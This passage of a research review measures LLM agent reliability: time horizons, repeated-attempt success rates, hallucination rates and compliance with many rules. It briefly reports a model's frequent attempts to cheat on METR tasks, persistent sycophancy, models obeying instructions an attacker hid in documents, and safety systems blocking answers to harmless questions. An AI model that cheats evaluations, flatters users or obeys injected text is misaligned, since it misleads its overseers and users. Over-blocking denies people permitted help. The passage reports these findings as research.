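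Mittal's results give this idea some support. In 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of failure per step described the decline in success better than a straight line or a sudden threshold. But the exceptions can be large. The larger Qwen2.5 model succeeded 87 percent of the time at eight steps but only 13 percent at 16, where a constant chance of failure per step would have implied 76 percent.

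METR's own figures depart from the constant-failure model in the other direction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, where a constant chance of failure would give 44 minutes. For the earlier model o3, the figures are 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. The ratio between the two horizons is 5.5 for GPT-5 and 4.6 for o3, instead of the predicted 3.1. As tasks get longer, success falls sooner than predicted, but then more gradually.

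Differences between tasks could explain this, because each task can fit Ord's model even if the whole set does not. METR reports that among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time at about a third, fails every time at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its 50 percent horizon over the whole set is 2.6 hours and its 80 percent horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 4.1.

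The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This is hard to reconcile with a constant chance of failure per minute, under which an agent that succeeds at 97 percent of two-minute tasks should succeed at only 63 percent of 30-minute tasks. It also means that extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

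The constant-hazard model is a useful first approximation but a poor basis for precise forecasts. The risk of error often rises over the course of a long task. Across a mixed set of tasks, the success rate can fall more slowly than the model predicts, because the tasks the agent can still complete are the ones that suit it.

### Are the strict horizons keeping up?

METR describes the trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons as very similar, which would keep the ratio between them roughly constant. The ratio rose from 4.6 for o3 to 5.5 for GPT-5, but this increase is too small to show otherwise. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* found a trend towards flatter success curves, which would increase the ratio, but described it as noisy. Across all companies, the trend became statistically significant only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added.

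Newer models do not settle the question, because even their 50 percent horizons are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the exact number literally. The ends of that interval differ by a factor of 12, far more than any plausible change in the ratio. When METR (2026) expanded its task set in January 2026, it had human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. It considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's frequent attempts to cheat.

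The rise in time horizons is more certain than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tried different ways of treating human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's early estimate of a doubling every seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, and reports that METR's November 2026 update, which added much longer tasks, still found exponential growth in some capabilities. These doubling times reflect all kinds of progress, not just larger models.

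METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Extrapolation is not a reliable substitute, because two methods give estimates that differ by a factor of four. Ord's model would put the 99 percent horizon for GPT-5 at about two minutes, while extending a curve of the type METR uses through GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent points gives about 30 seconds. Both are far shorter than the headline figure of more than two hours.

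The gap may be even wider for everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google for work inside the companies with an extrapolation from METR's results. The extrapolated 80 percent horizon for September 2026 is 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which would put the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. But METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which Naam reconstructs from scores on a capability index. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier ones.

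## Are the newest models more reliable or only more capable?

The newest models are more reliable as well as more capable, at least on tests that count failures directly. They fail less often on a single attempt, and most also vary less from one attempt to the next. Rabanser and colleagues concluded that reliability lags behind accuracy, but their score largely leaves out how often a model fails, so it can stay flat even when models fail less often. It is much less clear how much of the improvement comes from model size.

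### Sixteen correct answers

The easy prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* form 136 families, each with a seed prompt and three variants that set the same kind of task with a different picture, names or layout. Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. From those runs they estimated family pass^4, the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each of a family's four prompts four times.

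The top five models get about 97 percent of single attempts right, and their family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers, averages 85.8 percent. If their errors were independent, that average would be about 0.97^16, or 61 percent, so the errors must cluster. Mostly the models fail the same prompts repeatedly. If a model always solved 97 percent of the prompts and never solved the other 3 percent, repeating a prompt would change nothing, so the 16 answers would depend only on the four different prompts. The chance of success would then be 0.97^4, or 89 percent. The actual average is much closer to 89 percent than to 61 percent.

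OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models, scores 97.8 percent on single attempts, 97.9 percent at pass@4 and 97.5 percent at pass^4. Nearly all of its failures must therefore come from about a dozen of the 544 prompts, which it gets wrong almost every time. Averaged over all 18 models, only about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model failed in all six runs. The rest comes from prompts with mixed results.

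Failures cluster much less by family. In most families where a top-12 model failed at all, it failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three in every run. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a pass^4 of 93.8 percent on single prompts. Its family pass^4 is 80.5 percent, compared with the 77.4 percent expected if failures on related prompts were independent.

The top five models' pass@4 on single prompts is 97 to 98 percent, so each has a few prompts that it practically cannot do. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, because the top models' family pass@4 is 99.3 to 100 percent. Pass@4 on single prompts is a better guide. Family pass@4 is weak evidence because it requires only one correct answer out of 16, so a model that could never solve three of the four prompts would still get full marks if it solved the fourth.

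Different models also tend to fail the same prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 errors in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced only 11 errors. The variant may be harder than it looks, or its answer key may be wrong, although human reviewers had checked it. When Kelly and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 audit the failures, it flagged about 3 percent of the wrong answers as possibly right. If those cases are spread evenly over the models, they make up about an eighth of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures. As a model improves, such mistakes in the test account for a larger share of its recorded failures.

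People also make mistakes on these questions. Four people answered each seed prompt once, without tools, and got 90.8 percent right on the seeds in the final test. That is lower than the best models' success rate on single attempts, even though Kelly and colleagues had removed every seed that fewer than three of the four people solved.

### Better at reasoning than at seeing

About 73 percent of the wrong answers are errors of visual perception. The most common are misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31 percent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). Many answers are almost right, with a count off by one or a single wrong element in a list. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, are a recurring cause. The shares are approximate because a model labeled only one failed answer per prompt, but a second model assigned the same cause in 84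 percent of cases.

Across all the candidate seeds, people were most accurate on vision tasks (84 percent) and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic tasks (76 percent). The order is reversed for the models, so a user who assumes that a model can do whatever people find easy will be wrong most often on vision tasks.

Extra reasoning effort helps mainly with text. Most of these models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Raising it from low to high lifts Gemini 4 Carbon's family pass^4 from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain is 28.5 points on following strict formatting rules or prohibitions, and 1.9 points on counting objects. More reasoning is unlikely to help much if the model has misread the image.

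GPT-6.2 Astra's results show which failures reasoning removes:

| Effort | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Highest | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |

Extra effort makes this model succeed consistently on prompts it could already solve sometimes, which removes nearly all of its erratic failures. Pass@4 is the same at both effort settings, so extra effort removes almost none of the persistent failures, where four quick attempts would all be wrong.

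A small amount of reasoning can help a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a cheaper and faster model, has a family pass^4 of 8.0 percent with no reasoning, 36.6 percent at low effort and 44.7 percent at high effort. Two of the Gemini 4 models show no measurable gain beyond low effort.

### One generation to the next

Kelly and colleagues also ran the test on 11 older models, which allows a comparison between generations. The pairs below leave out the seven models they used to select difficult prompts, because that selection directly biases the results against those models. Each model ran at the highest effort tested. The "pass@4 minus pass^4" column measures how erratic a model is on single prompts, in percentage points. The last column is one minus family pass^4.

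| Older → newer model | Failure rate, single attempts | Pass@4 minus pass^4 | Failure rate, families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.8% → 2.7% | 9.6 → 2.6 | 45.8% → 13.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra → GPT-6.1 Terra | 18.4% → 5.3% | 16.2 → 4.8 | 61.0% → 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna → GPT-6 Luna | 24.1% → 25.2% | 21.0 → 24.5 | 71.4% → 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 → 5.5 | 18.7% → 8.8% | 9.0 → 6.4 | 52.7% → 37.0% |
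| Claude Sonnet 5 → 5.5 | 33.4% → 8.3% | 19.1 → 5.3 | 67.1% → 32.4% |

In four of the five pairs, the newer model is more reliable in both senses. It fails on less than half as many single attempts, and it is less erratic. The exception is Luna, OpenAI's smallest tier, where the changes are small enough to be noise.

The table probably exaggerates the gains somewhat. The selection panel included GPT-5.5 and several Claude models that came just before the older models in the table. Those older models probably share some of the panel's weaknesses, while developers have had more time to fix them in the newer ones. But only a very large bias could account for a reduction from 33 percent to 8 percent.

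In each of the four pairs that improved, family failures fell by a smaller proportion than single-attempt failures. For Claude Opus, single-attempt failures fell by 53 percent and family failures by only 30 percent. A family counts as failed whether the model makes one error in it or sixteen, so a model can eliminate many of its errors in a family and still fail it.

### A study that finds reliability lagging

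Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested agents instead of single answers and reached a gloomier conclusion. They ran 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used the 165 tasks in the validation set of GAIA, which tests general assistants on work such as browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks without known errors from τ-bench, the customer-service test. Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while the overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, part of the project's online dashboard, concludes that scaling alone will not solve the reliability problem.

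They divide reliability into four dimensions, borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power:

- Consistency is how similar repeated runs are in their results, their sequence of actions and their cost.
- Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
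- Safety is how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide rare disasters.

To measure the consistency of results, they run each task five times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. They then average this over all tasks. The possible values for one task are:

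| Successful runs out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from accuracy, so they count an agent as perfectly consistent on a task whether it fails every time or succeeds every time.

Reliability has improved in some ways. Recent models' confidence matches their overall success rate much better than before, and the most recent models break far fewer rules. The most common remaining violations are wrong charges and refunds. Agents have improved less at distinguishing the tasks they solved from the ones they failed, and on GAIA, some of the newest models are worse at this than older ones. Consistency is still low for all the models.

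Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They explain that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more. That is plausible for the sequence of actions. For results, a simpler explanation under the formula is that a small model may be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time.

### How a score can stay flat while failures fall

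A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an old agent always solves four of ten tasks and never solves the other six. A new agent always solves eight of them and solves the other two in 60 percent of attempts. The failure rate falls from 60 percent to 8 percent, and pass^4 rises from 40 percent to about 83 percent. But the consistency score falls from 1.00 to 0.81, because the new agent often but not always solves two tasks that the old agent always failed.

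The robustness measure also does not reflect how often an agent fails, because it is a ratio of accuracies. If rewording the instructions lowers one agent's accuracy from 40 to 36 percent and another's from 90 to 81 percent, both score 0.9. The first agent then fails 64 percent of the time and the second 19 percent.

An agent that fails every task and reports zero confidence likewise gets the maximum score for predictability. So an agent that solves the same one task out of ten every time, and reports full confidence on that task and zero on the others, could score as high overall as an agent that never fails.

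Two other choices keep the overall score from rising. Most models are already close to the maximum on tool failures and changed data formats, two of the three parts of robustness, so better models have little room to improve there. The score also omits safety, one of the dimensions that improved most clearly.

Failures can therefore fall a lot while the score stays flat, so a flat score can't show that models are no more dependable than they were. It measures only whether agents have become steadier and more self-aware, apart from solving more tasks. That matters to anyone deciding which jobs to hand over to them. Low consistency is also a real finding about capable agents, since an agent that solves 80 percent of tasks could in principle solve the same 80 percent every time.

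Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. For consistency of results, this is guaranteed only if the agent is already close to perfect on the tasks in question. If an agent's average success rate is a, its consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 70 percent accuracy this minimum is only 0.16, so consistency can still vary widely. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.92 at 98 percent.

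Rabanser and colleagues also address the objection that not everyone wants all of these qualities. Taking the same steps every time is useful if someone has to audit the work, but it may be a drawback in creative tasks. Four readers found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an early version of the paper, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the mistake in the conference version.

The two studies also cover different periods. GPT-5.5, one of the most recent models that Rabanser and colleagues tested, belongs to the older generation in the study by Kelly and colleagues, where its family pass^4 is 51.7 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 54.2 percent, GPT-6 Astra 83.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4. Most of OpenAI's improvement on that test therefore came with models that Rabanser and colleagues did not include. However, Kelly and colleagues used easy single questions, so agents may not have improved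 as much on long tasks.

### How long known weaknesses last

Documented failures tend to weaken or disappear in later models. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and compared its level in September 2026 with that in the original paper. By then, 22 effects had "expired", meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained. Another 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had grown stronger.

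The findings that no longer hold mostly concern simple failures of ability. Models used to miscount the letters in a word, overlook facts in the middle of a long text and give up correct answers when a user challenged them. Invented references are the clearest case. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55 percent of the works cited by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented references. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) puts the rate for leading models at or near zero.

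The time a weakness takes to disappear varies widely. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the journalist Губайловский reports an average of about 16 months for those that did disappear. The shortest-lived, a habit of reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, was gone within about six weeks. About 60 percent of the 50 weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

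Newer models still invent names of software packages, make up facts in niche subjects, obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, and show social biases, but less than before. The three effects that grew are models' preference for their own writing when they act as judges, uneven choices when asked for random numbers, and praise that follows what the user already likes. The headline on Губайловский's article, that models flatter more and more, is too broad. Six of the eleven findings about flattery and deception no longer hold.

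The study is good evidence that most known failures are repairable, but it doesn't measure how often models fail. A failure can count as repaired while its rate is still substantial. For example, a model that invented 11 percent of its references would count as repaired, because 11 percent is a fifth of the original 55 percent. Researchers also tend to publish and cite the most striking failures, and extreme results usually look milder when someone repeats the experiment.

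The third problem is that developers read these papers too, so a model may now count the letters in "strawberry" correctly because its training included that question, without having become better at similar tasks. Kelly and colleagues found some evidence of such narrow learning. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail. But their prompts were new and unpublished, so the improvement between generations on that test can't come from memorized answers. Together, the two studies are stronger evidence of a general improvement than either is alone.

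### Wrong answers and honest gaps

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models answer from memory and can say that they don't know. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

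The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives the lowest hallucination rate of any leading model as 4 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. This doesn't mean that they answer 4 percent of the questions wrongly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, which also include partial answers and refusals:

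hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

This rate measures how a model responds to questions it can't answer correctly. A model that can answer almost no questions correctly can still score very well by declining to answer the rest. In one earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent. Another small model, LFM3-1.7B, is third in the current ranking, at 8 percent.

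The most accurate model, by contrast, gives a wrong answer to most of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79 percent of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It must therefore answer about 12 percent wrongly and decline or only partly answer the other 9 percent. Its hallucination rate is then 12 out of 21, or more than half.

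A newer model can have a higher hallucination rate than an older one and still give fewer wrong answers. Suppose an older model answers 57 percent of questions correctly, the top accuracy when GPT-5.5 led the ranking, and gives wrong answers to half of the rest. Its hallucination rate of 50 percent would be slightly better than that of Claude Fable 5.2, but it would give 21 or 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12 for the newer model. A user who relies on every answer is much better off with the newer one.

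The highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate have both improved. When GPT-5.5 led on accuracy, Artificial Analysis listed 17 percent as the lowest hallucination rate. The highest accuracy has since risen from 57 to 79 percent, which halves the share of questions that the best model fails to answer correctly. The real gain in accuracy is probably larger, because the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new version of the test. But Google's models have the lowest hallucination rate and Anthropic's have the highest accuracy, so no single model is best at both.

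### What changes along with the release date

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of scale, because size, data, training method and amount of reasoning can all change between releases. Queen and Zou fit their trends to release dates, so the trends combine the effects of everything that changed.

A model's price tier is a poor proxy for its size. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, reliability generally rises from a company's cheaper models to its flagship, but Google's mid-tier Gemini 4 Neon has a higher family pass^4 than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon (85.8 against 80.5 percent, with overlapping margins of error). Claude Opus 5.5 scores below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 largely because Anthropic's safety systems blocked 1.6 percent of its answers to harmless questions, which is unrelated to the network's ability. Counting those blocked answers as correct would raise its family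 pass^4 by 4.4 points.

At the highest effort tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol failed about a fifth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, though it used an average of only 274 reasoning tokens per prompt, compared with 1,653 for the older model. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement. The remaining explanations are size, data and training methods, and the test can't separate their effects.

The reasoning setting can change which of two models looks more reliable. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra has a family pass^4 of 92.4 percent, compared with 83.4 percent for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. At the low setting, the older model is ahead by 80.9 percent to 74.3 percent. The margins of error overlap at the low setting, so the older model may not be better there, but the newer model no longer has a large lead. GPT-6.2 Astra uses only 14 reasoning tokens per prompt at that setting and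 GPT-6 Astra uses 65, so the two models aren't doing the same amount of reasoning.

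## How much do written requirements help?

A developer can also keep the same model and state more clearly what it should produce. Written requirements can remove a large share of failures, especially when they specify something the model would otherwise have to guess. In one controlled experiment, a thorough specification nearly halved the failures in generated code. The gain is smaller when the model already has the information it needs. Models also rarely follow every rule on a long list.

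### Three levels of detail

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, asked 72 people trained in software requirements to write a Python function with ChatGPT-4o. Half wrote a function to suggest meeting times, and the other half wrote one to check whether limited resources could cover a set of requests. The task descriptions were deliberately vague. For example, the meeting task mentioned "typical working hours" without specifying them.

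Of three groups of 24, one started prompting straight away. Another first filled in a light template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The last group first filled in a full template, which also asked for invariants (conditions that must always hold), prohibited behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. Onagh and Nayebi then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. The lower rows of the table give the failure rate on these tests for each type of error.

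| | No template | Light template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failed tests, out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failure rate on all tests | 65% | 60% | 34% |
| Violated invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Missed edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |
| Omitted constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Wrong tie-breaking | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Compared with no template, the light template cut failures by 8.7 percent and the full one by 47.2 percent. Moving from the light template to the full one removed 42 percent of the remaining failures, so returns increased sharply at the second step instead of diminishing. But that step also required much more work, and three levels are too few to show where the gains level off. Even with the full template, only one program in 24 passed every test.

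The size of the effect is uncertain. The groups clearly differed in a simple comparison, but in a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the reduction from the full template could be between 7 and 76 percent, and the result is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The hidden tests also covered plausible rules that the task descriptions never mentioned, and the types of error they checked for closely match the headings of the full template. The experiment therefore shows the effect of a template that prompts people to think of the right kinds of rules, and a specification that missed those rules would presumably help less.

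Onagh and Nayebi attribute the gain to the whole process of specifying, including the planning it requires, and not only to the wording the model received. The number and length of prompts didn't explain the gain. People with the full template put only 60 percent of what they had specified into their prompts, so some of the remaining failures may involve rules the model never received.

The results were mixed after participants received a new requirement, such as a ban on meetings that start after 3 p.m. on Fridays. Previously passing tests failed after the revision in two programs from the group with no template, two from the light-template group and four from the full-template group. The reported averages imply totals of 2, 9 and 4 newly failing tests, respectively. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that full specifications make such setbacks less severe, but that is true only in comparison with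 the light template. Eight affected programs are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

The revision also nearly closed the gap between the two templates. Onagh and Nayebi report the share of tests participants expected to pass and how far off those estimates were. Together, these figures imply failure rates after the revision of about 60 percent with no template, 27 percent with the light one and 26 percent with the full one. The light template may therefore need a second round of work to be effective, though the experiment can't show why it caught up.

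GPT-4o was an old model by November 2026, and newer models may guess more of the unstated requirements correctly, but even older models guess many of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and a Llama model, and found that in 41 percent of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time.

Stated rules still matter for much newer models. In *FDE-Gym*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had agents improve a simulated customer's software, with a score of 0 for no improvement and 1 for matching an expert's solution. The three leading models scored 0.73 to 0.82 when the instructions spelled out the rules and constraints, and 0.39 to 0.62 when the agents had to discover them. The fuller instructions also explained how the result would be scored, which may account for part of the gap.

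### When the model already has the information

Written requirements seem to help less when the model already has the facts and only has to present them properly. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied the message an agent sends when it finishes a task, which is usually all that the person who requested the work reads. They call a reply unusable if it relies on information that this person hasn't seen, is in the wrong language or doesn't answer the request. For example, one reply cited "R07", the agent's own reference number for a research paper.

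Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the replies from the requester's position. It agreed with the majority of five human judges 82 percent of the time. It rated 54 percent of 480 replies from eight models unusable.

Jiang and colleagues then had the models rewrite their replies at 256 points in these conversations, keeping the earlier work unchanged. In one condition, a message just before the reply listed what it must contain: an answer to the latest question, what the agent did, the result, the next step, where to check the evidence and a definition of any name the user had not seen. The share of unusable replies fell from 52 to 43 percent, a reduction of about a fifth. Factual errors and omissions also fell, from 1.41 to 1.07 per reply.

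| Model | Unusable by default | Unusable with stated requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 66% | 53% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 47% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56% | 47% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 22% |

Seven of the eight models improved. Each figure comes from only 32 replies, so the increase for MiniMax M3 is two replies and the decrease for GPT-5.6 Sol is one.

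A separate writing step had no measurable benefit. When the models wrote the reply in a new conversation with the same requirements, 42 percent of replies were unusable. This differs from the result with the requirements alone by 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. When the models were only told what the user had and hadn't seen, 50 percent of replies were unusable, which is not clearly different from the default. But that notice came at the start of the conversation, while the requirements came right before the reply, so position may explain part of the requirements' advantage.

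Having a second model revise the finished reply under the same requirements lowered the rate to 36 percent. Human judges who didn't know which version they were reading confirmed the improvement.

The two experiments measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The gain may have been larger in the programming experiment because the specification settled questions that the task description left open, which would count as supplying missing context under Majumdar's theory. In the other experiment, the agents already knew what "R07" meant and only had to explain it.

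### The arithmetic of many rules

Even if one requirement helps, adding dozens can make a model less likely to follow them all. Suppose a model follows each of 20 rules 99 percent of the time, and its lapses are independent. It then follows all 20 in 0.99^20, or about 82 percent, of its answers. The same calculation applies to long tasks, with steps in place of rules.

| Each rule followed | All of 5 rules | All of 20 rules | All of 100 rules |
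|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Assuming that lapses are independent gives close to the lowest possible rate of following all 20 rules. That rate would be 80 percent if two lapses never occurred in the same answer, and 99 percent if lapses always occurred together. Real lapses cluster a little. *ComplexIF* (2026) found that models did better than independence predicts by 3 percentage points with two constraints and 6 points with three. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a weak average correlation of 0.07 between lapses.

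Results depend heavily on whether researchers count the rules a model follows or the answers that follow every rule. The best-known test, from *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025), counts rules. Twenty models had to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. At 500, the best model included only 68 percent of them.

That result is out of date. When Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated the test in 2026, newer models included all 500 words. According to Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, GPT-5.5 included 99 percent of the words when given up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000.

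These scores don't mean that a model can follow 5,000 rules. A report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words still leaves out about 50, so it fails a user who needs every word. Including a word is also one of the easiest rules to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o included required keywords 98 percent of the time but met a specific character count only 62 percent of the time, even when that was the only rule.

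Counting only answers that break no rule gives a much less favourable picture. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. The table gives the percentage of essays with no violations for three of the models:

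| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |

This decline is larger than it would be if models followed each rule as reliably in a long list as in a short one. If lapses are independent, Claude Sonnet 5's result with 10 rules implies that it follows each rule 99.4 percent of the time. At that rate, 77 percent of its essays would follow all 40 rules, but only 24 percent did. The implied compliance with each rule is 98.6 percent with 20 rules and 96.5 percent with 40. The real drop in compliance with each rule is probably steeper, because the added rules about single words are easier than the five fixed ones.

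Vasileva found a similar double effect when giving models 1 to 12 rules and checking their answers with a program. Averaged over 15 models, each added rule reduced compliance with the individual rules to about 92 percent of its previous level. With eight rules, models followed each one 41 percent of the time and all eight in 5.7 percent of answers. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed every rule in less than half of its answers once there were seven rules, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so once there were six.

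Models differ widely around these averages. If every model followed each of eight rules 41 percent of the time, and lapses were independent, only 0.08 percent of answers would follow all eight. The actual figure is about 70 times as high, partly because a few strong models raise it. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed 22.4 percent of the individual rules and satisfied the complete list in 22.4 percent of answers, so each answer must have followed either every rule or none. A formatting problem is a more likely cause than separate lapses.

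How answers are checked can also change these results. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a comparison in which a model acting as judge accepted 65.7 percent of answers to prompts with ten instructions, while a program that checked the same requirements accepted 21.3 percent.

### Rules that conflict

Compliance falls partly because some rules are incompatible. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random combinations from a set of 22 rules. With one rule, three models complied about 96 percent of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 percent of the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 percent and GPT-5-mini 20 percent.

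In one example with eight rules, GPT-5-mini wrote its answer in JSON, as required, a strict data format that other programs can read. This made it impossible to follow four of the other rules, including ones that required a section heading and a closing summary line, and the user got no warning that the model hadn't followed them.

Of the 231 possible pairs of rules, 15 are impossible to satisfy together, such as a maximum of 50 words and a minimum of 150. A random list of 20 of the 22 rules contains about 12 of these pairs on average, so part of the measured decline was unavoidable. The JSON rule is incompatible with nine others. Obeying it means breaking all nine, which a model could otherwise follow, so part of the gap between models may come from differences in which rules they give up.

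Other pairs of requirements can be satisfied together but still clash. Anand and Chattaraj estimate that about 12 percent of the remaining pairs clash this way, but the figure is rough because it falls just outside their confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6 percent. For example, the model they examined never managed to combine a list of exactly five bullet points with a section on assumptions. Rules can also help each other, as when a required section gives the model a natural place for the sources it must cite.

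Vasileva's rules were closer to puzzles, and conflicts among them were even more common. The software that assembled the prompts rejected about 32 percent of the random combinations of four rules and 98 percent of those with 12. Compliance still fell among the combinations that passed, so logical conflict can't be the only cause.

No model, however large, can satisfy two rules that contradict each other, so every output fails a specification that contains both. Removing one of the rules or stating which takes precedence fixes the problem.

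### Rules that get lost

Models also fail to apply rules that are compatible. Researchers often describe this as a loss of attention, meaning that the rule is in the prompt but has too little influence on the output. Kutomanov isolated the effect by giving GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of non-conflicting rules for replacing one word with another. The model made at least 95 percent of the replacements correctly only up to about 37 or 38 rules, or about half as many when every word in the text needed replacing.

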